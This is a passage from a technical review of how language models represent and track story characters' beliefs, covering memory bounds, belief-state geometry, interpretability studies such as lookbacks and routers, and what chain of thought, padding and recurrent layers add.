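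The framework stops this regress by assigning each agent a level. A level-0 agent has no models of other agents' reasoning and treats their actions as part of the environment. A level-1 agent has probabilities over level-0 models, a level-2 agent has probabilities over level-1 models, and so on. To predict another agent's action, an agent has to work out the best action under each of its models of that agent. With one other agent and ten models at each level, a level-3 agent may have to solve about 10³ = 1,000 level-0 problems. Here, higher orders do require more computation, because each level multiplies the number of decision problems.

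The number of models also grows over time, because the other agent receives observations that the first cannot see, and each possible observation would change its beliefs differently. With two possible observations at each step, one initial model can become 1,024 after ten steps, just as hidden coin flips multiply the worlds in dynamic epistemic logic.

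## How many agents' beliefs fit in a model's activations

A reader needs memory for each possibility it has to distinguish and for each additional person. A transformer can work on many people's beliefs in parallel without using more layers, but it has to hold the results in vectors of a fixed size. The width of these vectors could therefore limit how many people it can track.

### Counting the bits

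If each of m agents holds one of |X| possible beliefs, there are |X|ᵐ combinations, and distinguishing them all takes m·log₂|X| bits. For a ball under one of five cups, that is about 2.3 bits per agent, or about 7 bits for Ann, Bob and Cal and 2,300 bits for a thousand people. An ambiguous event can leave an agent with more than one cup in mind. There are 31 possible non-empty sets of cups, so recording which set an agent has in mind takes almost 5 bits.

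A vector of 4,096 numbers, a common width for mid-sized language models, holds 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. In principle, that is enough for the first-order beliefs of about 28,000 people. A real model could not use all of it for beliefs, because the same vector carries everything else the model has computed at that position, and later layers must be able to read the beliefs. Even so, an ordinary story has far fewer characters than this limit.

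Nested beliefs take more space to store. For 30 people who always know who else is watching, storing the 2³⁰ − 1 records separately would take about 2.5 billion bits. But the swaps and who watched each one determine all of these records. Each swap takes about 3.3 bits to specify the two cups and 30 bits to specify who watched, so a hundred swaps take about 3,300 bits.

### Asking before or after the story

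A transformer's attention can return to any earlier token in the story. A recurrent model reads the story once and keeps only a summary of fixed size, so the timing of the question matters much more. If "Where does Sally think the marble is?" comes before the story, the model can ignore everyone else. It only has to store Sally's current belief and one more bit for whether she is in the room. If the question comes afterwards, the summary must contain the answer for every person the question might name. With fewer than m·log₂|X| bits, two different combinations of beliefs must lead to the same summary. The model will then be wrong about one of them when asked about a person whose belief differs between the two.

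Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, proved a gap of this kind for a task they call sparse averaging. Each position in the input has a piece of data and a list of q positions, and the model must output the average of the data at the listed positions. With N positions, a recurrent network needs a summary of at least about N bits, while a single attention head needs vectors of length about q, however long the input is. Looking up one person's record is the case q = 1.

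Whether the question comes before or after the story can matter for a text-generating transformer too, because it processes the story without access to a later question. The order makes little difference for overwriting events, since the model can find the last move Sally saw once it reads her name. For permuting events, an early question about Cal lets the model compose only the swaps Cal saw. If the question comes late, the model has to run the doubling method for everyone and keep each person's partial results in a separate part of the vectors, unless Cal saw so few swaps that the model can gather them all at the question.

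### What attention can bring to one position

Limits on width usually come from communication complexity, which counts the bits that people must exchange to solve a problem when each has only part of the input. In the table, H is the number of attention heads, d the length of each head's vectors and p the number of bits per number.

| Task | What the model needs | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average the data at q listed positions | vectors of length about q or more | one, with one head |
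| For each number in a list of N, decide whether it and two others sum to a multiple of M | heads or vector length that grow as a power of N | one |
| Compose two functions with n entries each | H(d + 1)p ≥ n·log₂ n | one |
| Compose L functions given in N tokens | Hdp > N^(2^(−4L)) | L |

The third row comes from *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024). An example of a belief question of this form is "Where does Ann's brother think the ball is?", asked after a text that lists each person's brother and where each person thinks the ball is. The model has to identify Ann's brother and then look up where he thinks the ball is.

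The proof splits the text among three people. Grace has the sentences about brothers, Faye has the sentences about beliefs, and Xavier has the question. At the question, each attention head computes a weighted average of values, which splits into contributions from the three parts:

y = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

F is the weighted sum of the values in Faye's sentences, and F′ is the sum of their weights. Faye can therefore do her part by sending Xavier d + 1 numbers per head, or H(d + 1)p bits in total. The weights depend on Ann's name but not on her brother's, because the layer has not yet computed who he is, so Faye's message has to work for every possible brother. There are nⁿ functions from n people to n beliefs. If the message has fewer than n·log₂ n bits, two of these functions produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which is correct.

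If only |X| beliefs are possible, the same argument gives H(d + 1)p ≥ m·log₂|X|, the same bit count as before. When the information available at a position doesn't yet determine whose record is needed, that single position has to take in everyone's. For 32 heads with vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 66,048 bits. The bound rules out the original task for more than about 5,300 people and the five-cup version for more than about 28,000.

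Even beyond that size, the theorem guarantees only some errors. A layer that can carry nine tenths of the required bits must be wrong on at least one in 30 random questions. Real layers may do much worse, because the proof lets Faye compress her information in any way, whereas attention can only send weighted sums. For this reason, Peng and colleagues think such bounds overestimate what the model can do.

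The larger weakness of the result is that it covers only one layer. With two layers, the first can fetch the brother's name and the second can look up his belief, and neither has to carry more than one record. Even plain lookup can require a second layer. If a list of birthplaces ends with "where was Einstein born?" and the answer must appear at the last token, a single layer has to gather the information before that token has received the name "Einstein". Sanford and colleagues also proved their bound on triples only for a single layer, and conjectured that deeper models have the same difficulty.

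The last row gives the bound that Chen, Peng and Wu proved for L layers. Their proof treats each block of text as a player and each layer as a round of messages. Players with later text can question those with earlier text, but the earlier players forget the questions. For real models, the bound is far too weak to give a practical limit on the number of characters in a story. With two layers and Hdp = 65,536, it rules out composing two functions only when the text has at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens.

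Models that rely on a running summary face a much tighter limit. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves that a state-space model with L layers can compose L + 3 functions only if d²p is at least proportional to N/L³, where d is the size of its state, p is its precision, and N measures the size of the functions' tables. If L and p are fixed, d must therefore grow at least in proportion to the square root of N.

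### When the model is uncertain

The bit count applies only when a model has determined exactly what each agent believes. If the model is uncertain, it must store probabilities, and the memory required depends on how it represents them. With three agents and five possible places, there are 125 combinations of beliefs. Their probabilities sum to 1, so storing the joint distribution takes 124 numbers. If the agents' beliefs are independent given what the model has read, it needs only 4 numbers per agent, or 12 in total.

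Research on belief geometry studies how transformers store such probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The best possible predictor keeps a list η of probabilities over the hidden states and updates it after each token x:

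η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of the processes has three hidden states, so η is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. The activations formed the same fractal in a flat two-dimensional slice of the model's 64-dimensional vectors. In a second process, many different values of η give the same prediction for the next token. The model still represented these values differently, although this was visible only in the combined activations from all layers. The model therefore stored information about later tokens as well as the next one.

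Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, then combined five independent processes with three-dimensional hidden states into a single stream of tokens. A joint record needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate records need 10 in total. In the trained model, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. Models with vectors of length 480 also learned separate records, although the joint record would have fit. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, the five processes were no longer independent given the tokens, so separate records lost information. The models still learned separate records first and used more dimensions only later in training.

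### Agents in a feedback loop

Those five processes did not react to each other, but people in a story do. *Beliefs in feedback* models each agent as a stochastic automaton with a hidden state. At each step, the automaton receives an input, produces an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the input and the old state. Each agent's actions are the other's inputs, so the two form a loop.

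The main theoretical result is that an observer who sees every action can keep a separate posterior for each agent. If r and s are the hidden states of the two agents, and the observer's probabilities for them are independent at the start, then at every later step

Pr(r, s | actions so far) = Pr(r | actions so far) · Pr(s | actions so far)

The agents influence each other only through their actions, so once the observer has seen Ann's message to Bob, Ann's hidden state provides no further information about how Bob will react. An agent's record may also have to include its latest action if the other agent has not yet responded to it.

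The paper tests this with a game of telephone, in which N agents sit in a ring and each receives the previous agent's output. Each agent has three hidden states and three possible actions, so its record covers nine combinations.

| Agents | Joint record, 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions | Separate records, 8N dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 3 | 728 | 24 |
| 4 | 6,560 | 32 |
| 5 | 59,048 | 40 |

The researchers trained four-layer transformers with vectors of length 120 on these games and counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the final layer. For three to five agents, the count was within one of the number that exact separate records would need. Exact joint records would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions, or 2.5 to 11 times as many. These numbers are smaller than those in the table because the posteriors vary much more in some directions than in others. A complete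 joint record for three or more agents could not have fit in these vectors, so these results are weaker evidence of a preference for separate records than the earlier experiment with vectors of length 480.

To check that the models used the records, the researchers replaced one agent's posterior in the final layer with the posterior from another sequence. In a loop of two agents, this moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the one an ideal observer would make if only that agent's posterior had changed. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. Because the edit came after the last layer, it tested how the model turns its posteriors into a prediction, not how it updates them.

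The method failed for some processes. In two loops that included a particular two-state automaton, replacing a posterior closed only 69% to 90% of the gap in three of the four cases. In the fourth, it moved the prediction further from the target. The paper does not explain these failures.

### Hiding one agent's actions

Separate records stop working when the observer misses some of the actions. Suppose Bob's hidden message was either "left" or "right", and Ann changed her state accordingly. Any evidence about Ann's state is also evidence about what Bob sent, and so about his state. The observer therefore has to track which of Ann's states go with which of Bob's.

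In the paper's example, two agents have five hidden states each. When the observer sees both agents' actions, 8 dimensions account for 95% of the variance in the exact posteriors. Hiding either agent's actions raises this to about 22, even though the observer receives less information. In trained transformers, the corresponding number averaged 16 with both agents visible and 27 to 28 with one hidden. It increased in all ten comparisons, though by only two dimensions in one of them. There was no consistent difference at a threshold of 80% of the variance.

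The memory a model needs to track beliefs in a story may therefore depend more on whether the text reveals what everyone did than on how many people there are. Tracking ten people whose actions are all visible can take less memory than tracking a few whose actions are partly hidden.

### From hidden states to views of the world

The "beliefs" in this research are the model's posteriors, not the agents' own views of the world. The telephone game has nothing like the marble in the Sally-Anne false-belief test, whose location an agent could be wrong about. The theorem also covers more than agents in the ordinary sense, because the paper proves that any process producing two streams of tokens can be described as two automata in a loop. Separate records in a model are therefore not evidence that it represents people with minds.

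The result would carry over if an agent's hidden state were its view of the world. The event-and-observer model already has this form. Sally is an automaton whose state is where she thinks the marble is, and whose input at each step is either the event she sees or nothing. If the text reveals every event and who saw it, the transformer can update its record of each person's beliefs separately.

A model cannot track beliefs with just one separate record per person if several people see something that the text leaves out. Suppose ten people look into a box that contains one of five objects, and the story does not name it. Each person is equally likely to believe that the box contains any one of the five, but all ten certainly agree. Ten separate records would put the chance of agreement at about one in two million. A model can represent the agreement correctly by keeping a set of ten records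 for each possible object. That takes 204 numbers, compared with almost 49 million for a joint record of the contents and everyone's beliefs. But the number of sets multiplies with every further fact that the story leaves out.

Nested beliefs also require a finer division than one record per agent. If each of three people has a belief about the ball and a belief about what each of the other two thinks, and each belief has five possible states, then each person has 5³ = 125 possible combined states. One record per person takes 3 × 124 = 372 numbers, while one record per belief takes 9 × 4 = 36. The experiments on separate agents don't show whether training would produce one record per belief.

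It is also uncertain whether large language models keep such records when they read ordinary text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences of letters generated by hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. A linear map could recover the posteriors from the activations, and changing the posteriors encoded there affected the models' predictions. However, each sequence came from a single process, so the experiment did not test whether the models separate several agents. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B's activations on web text. Five of 13 candidates passed the main test, but the candidates seemed to represent properties such as grammatical person and formality.

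A direct test would use stories in which characters hold false beliefs, and vary the number of characters while keeping the events the same. Researchers would replace the model's record of what Sally thinks and check whether its answers about Sally change while those about Anne and the marble's true location stay the same. They could then hide who saw each move and measure whether the records become entangled, as they do in the feedback loop.

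## How trained models follow beliefs through a story

A trained model may use none of the methods described so far and might instead rely on the wording of a story. To find out which algorithm it uses, researchers change its internal vectors and check how its answers change.

### Two characters and two drinks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied belief tracking with CausalToM, a set of simple stories. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The task is to state what one of them believes a container holds. The instructions specify that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see, so if Bob cannot see Carla, the correct answer to what he believes is in the cup is "unknown".

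Only three of the 15 models tested answered correctly more than 80% of the time both on stories that specify who can see whom and on stories that leave this out.

| Model | Stories without visibility sentences | Stories with them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |

The researchers analysed only these three models, and only on stories the models got right. The results therefore explain how a model succeeds at the task, but not why the other twelve did worse.

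The main method was the interchange intervention, in which the researchers ran a model on two stories, copied a vector from the second run into the first at one layer, and let the first run finish. If the vector holds what a proposed algorithm would put there, the answer should change as the algorithm predicts. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories.

### Labels that point to words

The models give each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a label that marks it as the first or second of its kind. They use these labels in what the paper calls a lookback. The model stores one copy of a label next to a piece of information and another at the place where it will need that information. Attention then matches the two copies and fetches what is stored there. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" takes two lookbacks:

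1. The vector at the word "coffee" holds copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, together with coffee's own label, "second drink". The question sends the labels for Carla and the cup to the last token. The binding lookback matches them and fetches "second drink".
2. The answer lookback uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the intermediate label comes from a second story, in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, and the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the last token's vector from this run into the original one. The model should then output "tea" if the vector already contained the word, or "beer" if it contained only the label "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. "Beer" is not the correct answer to either question. The model consistently output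 "beer" when they copied the vector at layers 34 to 52. When they copied it after layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases.

Another experiment tested whether the model makes two copies of each label. Swapping the characters' and objects' labels in the story had little effect, because both copies changed together and still matched. When the researchers held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only one copy changed, the model gave the other drink. In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues traced the labels stored at the drinks to a 14-dimensional subspace.

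A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" adds a third lookup, the visibility lookback. The researchers copied vectors from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he cannot. Copying the vectors at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Copying those at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between these ranges, copying either set alone failed but copying both worked, as one would expect if each place holds one copy of a label. This lookup may fetch Carla's ordering ID, but stories with only two characters cannot settle this.

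Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed similar steps on BigToM, a benchmark with more varied stories, although the labels occupied different subspaces. The model may therefore have learned the same procedure in more than one form.

### Swaps and a tenth character

Lookbacks suit events that overwrite an object's state, because the text names the new state and the model only has to find the right mention. CausalToM is even simpler, since each container gets only one drink. If Carla refilled the cup, attention would also have to prefer the latest match, which the experiments do not test.

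The same two lookbacks would give the wrong answer after a swap. Suppose Carla watches someone exchange the contents of the bottle and the cup. The label at "coffee" still links it to the cup, so the lookbacks would give "coffee" for the cup, while the right answer is "beer". The model would have to update the labels or follow another link, and for a long series of swaps, it would have to compose the swaps.

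A tenth character would need a tenth distinguishable label but not another round of attention, since attention compares a label with all the stored ones at once. Tracking who can see whom is harder, because ten characters form 90 ordered pairs. Prakash and colleagues found that the models began to have trouble with this at three characters. In stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models succeeded when nobody could see anyone else, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same two lookbacks. None of the models consistently solved the stories that included visibility sentences.

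A third character does not in principle require more layers, so this failure probably reflects what the models learned. But the lookups they did learn are spread over many layers. In the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the three lookbacks extend from about layer 10 to layer 56. This supports Mozer and colleagues' concern that a model can run out of layers on a short story.

### Two learned ways to compose swaps

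Li and colleagues studied how models learn to follow swaps by training them on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The model had to give the arrangement of the objects after every step. They compared the model with four possible algorithms.

| Algorithm | What the model has computed after l layers | Found in trained models? |
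|---|---|---|
| Sequential | the arrangements after roughly the first l events | no |
| Parallel | every arrangement, once l reaches a fixed number | no |
| Associative | the combined effect of the last 2ˡ events at each position | yes |
| Parity-associative | first whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, then the rest as in the associative algorithm | yes |

The associative algorithm is the doubling method, a version of the balanced tree. The parity-associative algorithm first checks whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 arrangements of five objects. A model can track this by alternating between two states with each swap.

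Two tests distinguished the algorithms. One used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the current arrangement from a model's vectors. The share of positions where the probe succeeds should grow steadily with depth in a sequential model and double with each layer in an associative one.

The other test changed the first event and then restored the original vectors at the first t positions in one layer. This brings back the original answer only if information about the first event has not yet moved beyond position t. In an associative model, the distance it has moved doubles with each layer.

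The results matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes matched different ones. Li and colleagues caution that matching an algorithm's pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses exactly that algorithm.

No model worked sequentially, which is unsurprising because 100 steps do not fit into Pythia-160M's 12 layers. The more informative result is that none used the parallel algorithm for three objects, which needs only a fixed number of layers. Instead, the models learned a method whose depth grows with the length of the sequence, just as they did for five objects. The theoretical boundary between four and five objects may therefore have little effect on what models learn in training. This would also help explain why models had trouble even with the solvable problems on StateBench,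 the benchmark graded by algebraic difficulty.

Which algorithm a model learned depended more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. The researchers could also steer the choice by training models on another task first. Models that first learned to predict only odd or even went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. Models that started from random weights and were first trained on next-token prediction, using artificial documents with recurring topics, always learned the associative one.

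### Shortcuts that fail on longer sequences

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* introduced the general idea of a shortcut in 2022. A shortcut replaces a long series of sequential updates with far fewer parallel layers. Besides its depth results on finite-state systems, the paper showed that ordinary training finds such shortcuts, but that they often fail on sequences that are longer than those in training or have a different mix of inputs.

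Li and colleagues saw the same with permutations. Their models were almost perfect up to roughly the training length, and then accuracy fell steeply. Associative models were generally more accurate on longer sequences. Parity-associative models could still tell whether a permutation was odd or even at lengths where they had begun to get the full permutation wrong.

In the light switch example, a shortcut can fail where step-by-step updating would not. A system that flips its record at each press does the same thing at the thousandth press as at the first. A model that counts the presses has to know which totals are odd, and if it trained on at most 100 presses, it has seen no examples of larger totals. The doubling method can also fail on longer sequences, because seven rounds cover 100 events and training never requires an eighth. A model could therefore follow a character's beliefs through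 stories as long as those it trained on, but lose track in a longer story made of the same kinds of events.

### Reading beliefs out of activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed Mistral-7B-Instruct directly for characters' beliefs, using stories from BigToM. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The researchers followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained two probes on each attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor believed it. Many heads allowed accurate prediction of the truth, but most did no better than chance for Noor's belief, except for a group in the middle layers where accuracy exceeded 80%.

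The standard objection to probing is that a probe is a separate classifier, so it can find information the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore shifted the activations along the directions their probes had found and asked the model what the characters believed.

| Direction of the shift | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it | Both versions correct |
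|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| "The character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The objection holds for the third row, because a direction that predicts the character's belief did not improve the answers. The direction in the last row, which came from a probe trained on the belief and the truth together, had a large effect. The share of stories with both versions correct almost doubled, so the direction did more than push the model towards the outdated answer.

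*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives a clearer case of information that is present in one place but used in another. Its prompts have the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour word classified the colour as Anna's belief or the truth with perfect accuracy, but the subspace that controlled the answer did not separate the two. In three model families, a subspace trained to change answers about Anna's belief had nearly as much effect on answers about reality.

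The models instead separated belief from reality at the question, where a component that Steele and colleagues call a router selects which of the two the answer comes from. They took the router from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would have answered with the true colour. The model then always answered with the colour Anna believed the object to be, not the colour from the other text.

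Interchange interventions can mislead too, because an inserted vector may affect the answer through a route the model does not normally use. The researchers therefore also removed the routers from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the router, at least for short prompts about one person and one object.

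### Beliefs, photographs and copied variables

The mechanism that handles false beliefs may not be specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes one group of attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that responds to whether a character's belief is out of date, and a later group that retrieves the answer. The first group responds in much the same way when a photograph shows a truck before it moved, or when a Python program copies a list before changing it. Adjusting these heads along a direction derived from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than adjusting them along a direction derived from beliefs.

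A model that shares machinery in this way can still treat beliefs and facts separately. *Mechanist* (2026) found separate heads in the Pythia models for judging facts and for reporting someone else's belief. Amplifying the heads relevant to each question improved performance by 15.3% in the 410-million-parameter model, but by only 3.5% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

A signal meaning "out of date" is enough for a Sally-Anne story, which has one outdated location and one current one. In the story with Ben, Sally and Anne hold different outdated beliefs, so the model must also identify whose belief the question is about. It might combine the signal with character labels like those in the lookbacks. Sahin and colleagues list this case, repeated updates and nested beliefs among those they have not tested.

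### Longer chains of belief

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., 2026) tested nested beliefs with stories in which each additional name in the question depends on a different event. When four frontier models answered directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth order. The paper also examined errors in two open models. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3-32B's were correct answers to a shorter version of the chain of names. For example, when asked what Ann thinks Bob thinks Cal thinks, a model might report what Ann thinks Bob thinks.

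The researchers then blocked the models' attention to one paragraph at a time. For correct answers, blocking the paragraph with the event that settles the full chain had the largest effect. When a model had answered for a shorter chain, it usually relied on the event that settles that chain instead. Blocking that event's paragraph had the largest effect in 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3.

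One possible reason is that each order of belief requires its own router. In preliminary tests, Steele and colleagues found that second-order beliefs used the same subspace for the answer as first-order beliefs, but had their own router. Each finding comes from a single model. If every order needs a separate router, training would have to produce each one from sentences that become rarer as the chain gets longer. A model without a router for fourth-order questions might then use one for a shorter chain, which would produce the errors that You and colleagues observed.

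## What chain of thought adds

In a single forward pass, each result has to appear in a higher layer than the results it depends on, so a long shuffle can use up all the layers. Chain of thought removes this problem by writing results down as tokens. Each token enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer, so every layer can use it. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore carry out roughly L·T steps in sequence instead of L.

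Information from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only through the token the model writes. That token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### How much each length of chain adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured the gain by the number of tokens t(n) that a model writes before it answers an input of length n. They proved that

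TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME~(n² + t(n)²)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer solves with t(n) written tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer, solves in about t(n) steps. The tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

| Tokens written | What the model can solve | Can it follow five cups at every length? |
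|---|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 | no, unless TC0 = NC1 |
| about log n | only problems in L | no, unless TC0 = NC1 |
| about n | at least every problem about a finite world | yes |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P | yes |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a logarithmic chain helps with. For a model with a fixed vocabulary, such a chain cannot help with five cups, because a threshold circuit can check every possible chain at once. With v tokens, there are v^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ v) possible chains of length c·log₂ n, which is polynomial in n. For each chain, the circuit tests whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it, and only the model's actual chain passes every test. Each test is a single forward pass, so the whole computation stays in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that logarithmic chains keep models with constant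 precision within AC0, a stricter limit, so these models cannot solve even the light switch problem.

With a linear chain, the model writes the new state after each event. At step k, it takes the last state it wrote, fetches event k from the story and looks up the new state in a feed-forward step. Fetching event k is the hard part, because attention compares vectors, not position numbers. The proof represents each number k by the vector (k, 1, −k, −1), scaled to length 1, so two of these vectors match perfectly only if their numbers are equal. The construction assumes that attention ignores everything except the best matches, and that the normalisation step is slightly more general than in ordinary transformers.

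With a polynomial-length chain of thought, a transformer can simulate a polynomial-time Turing machine. It writes one token per step, recording only what changed, and finds the contents of a memory cell by looking up the latest change to that cell. Conversely, a Turing machine can run all the transformer's forward passes in polynomial time, so transformers with polynomial-length chains solve exactly the problems in P.

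*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for models with constant precision. T written tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, because the model can write the output of one gate at a time. The paper's definition allows different settings for each input length, so chains of polynomial length cover slightly more than P.

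Small transformers have also been trained to compose rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than picking one of five at random. With the intermediate results written out, even models with few layers learned the task. When models had to predict the same intermediate results during training but could not read them back, those with few layers still failed. The gain therefore came from reading the results back, not just from the extra training signal.

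Transformers can solve more and more problems as their chains of thought get longer. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* proves, without relying on any conjecture, that for any reasonable length r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, chains of length r(n)^(1+ε) solve some problems that chains of length r(n) cannot. For example, some problems need more than n tokens but no more than n^1.01. So no single power of n is long enough for every problem in P.

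### A written record for the cups

A model following Ann, Bob and Cal could write one line after each swap.

| Event | Who sees it | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 2 | Ann, Bob, Cal | Ann 2, Bob 2, Cal 2 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | Ann, Bob | Ann 3, Bob 3, Cal 2 |
| Swap 3 and 4 | Ann | Ann 4, Bob 3, Cal 2 |
| Swap 1 and 4 | Ann, Cal | Ann 1, Bob 3, Cal 2 |

To write Cal's last entry, the model needs his previous entry, the two positions in the swap, and whether he saw the swap. This step takes the same few layers for the thousandth swap as for the first.

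The cost depends on how many beliefs the model records. For 40 events and 10 people who always know who else is watching, it is:

| Beliefs recorded | Entries per event | Entries for 40 events |
|---|---|---|
| One person's | 1 | 40 |
| Everyone's first-order beliefs | 10 | 400 |
| All first- and second-order beliefs | 55 | 2,200 |
| All beliefs up to fourth order | 385 | 15,400 |
| One record for every set of people | 1,023 | 40,920 |

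At three tokens per entry, the last row comes to more than 120,000 tokens. Tracking more people also takes more time in a chain of thought, although it does not inside the layers. Ten people's entries for the same swap do not depend on each other, but the model has to write them one after another. Encoding all ten positions in a single token would require a vocabulary of 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million tokens.

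A model can avoid writing most of these entries. If the question is given in advance, 40 entries are enough for any one nested belief, however many names it contains. The model can also write only the records that an event affects. If three of the ten people see each swap, only seven sets of people have a record to update each time, so the full record takes 280 entries instead of 40,920. Finally, the model's layers can compose eight swaps in three rounds of doubling, so it needs to write an entry only after every eighth swap, which takes 5 entries for one person and 50 for ten.

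A chain of thought of linear length is therefore enough for permuting events if the number of people is fixed. If the number of people grows with the story, recording everyone's first-order beliefs takes at most about n² entries, which is still polynomial.

When events are ambiguous, however, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no chain of thought of polynomial length can solve it unless P = PSPACE. The known algorithm takes an exponential number of steps but reuses the same memory. A model cannot erase its chain and adds a token at every step, so running that algorithm would produce an exponentially long text.

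### Filler tokens, loops and recurrent layers

Writing one token at a time is slow. A faster alternative is to add filler tokens, which are blanks that contain no results but give the model more positions to compute at. The model can process them all in parallel because they are fixed in advance. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with polynomially many blanks solve exactly the problems in TC0. Blanks could therefore provide space for all 1,023 records of ten people's beliefs, but they would not let a model follow five cups through every sequence unless TC0 = NC1.

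Merrill and Sabharwal describe the practical results of filler tokens as mixed. In an experiment by Jason Wei and others, models that wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning would have been did no better than models that answered directly. Li and colleagues use their theory to explain why. A dot carries no intermediate result, so the next forward pass has nothing new to build on.

Looping, which repeats a block of layers, does add sequential steps. With polynomially many blanks and about (log n)ᵈ repetitions, a transformer solves exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the version of TC0 that allows circuits of depth (log n)ᵈ. About log n repetitions are already enough to solve the five-cup problem. The depth still grows much more slowly than the length of a written record.

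A third option is to add recurrent layers. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid store their running summary of the text as a matrix S. Leaving out a factor that lets old information fade, the update is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, and the model computes the vectors k and v and the number β from the current token. Suppose that v is 0, β is close to 1 and k is (1, −1)/√2. The matrix in brackets then swaps two columns of the summary, just as a person swaps two cups. Without the factor of 2, it would average the two columns and lose track of which cup held the ball.

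Merrill and colleagues tested this with short programs that repeatedly reassign five variables. A recurrent model and a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers had almost perfect accuracy at every length tested, while a transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. Without the factor of 2, accuracy after 128 updates was 22% for the recurrent model and 36% for the hybrid, where chance is 20%. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use similar layers without this factor, so the near-perfect result does not apply to them.

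Hybrids can also solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Suppose five people hold keys to numbered lockers, a long list gives the contents of every locker, and the people then swap keys two at a time. To work out what is in Ann's locker, a model has to track the keys and then look up her locker in the list. A transformer cannot track the keys unless TC0 = NC1, and a recurrent model's fixed-size summary cannot hold a long enough list. In such tests, only the hybrid's accuracy remained essentially perfect. The training programs included checks that revealed intermediate states, so the experiment does not show whether a model would learn this from final answers alone.

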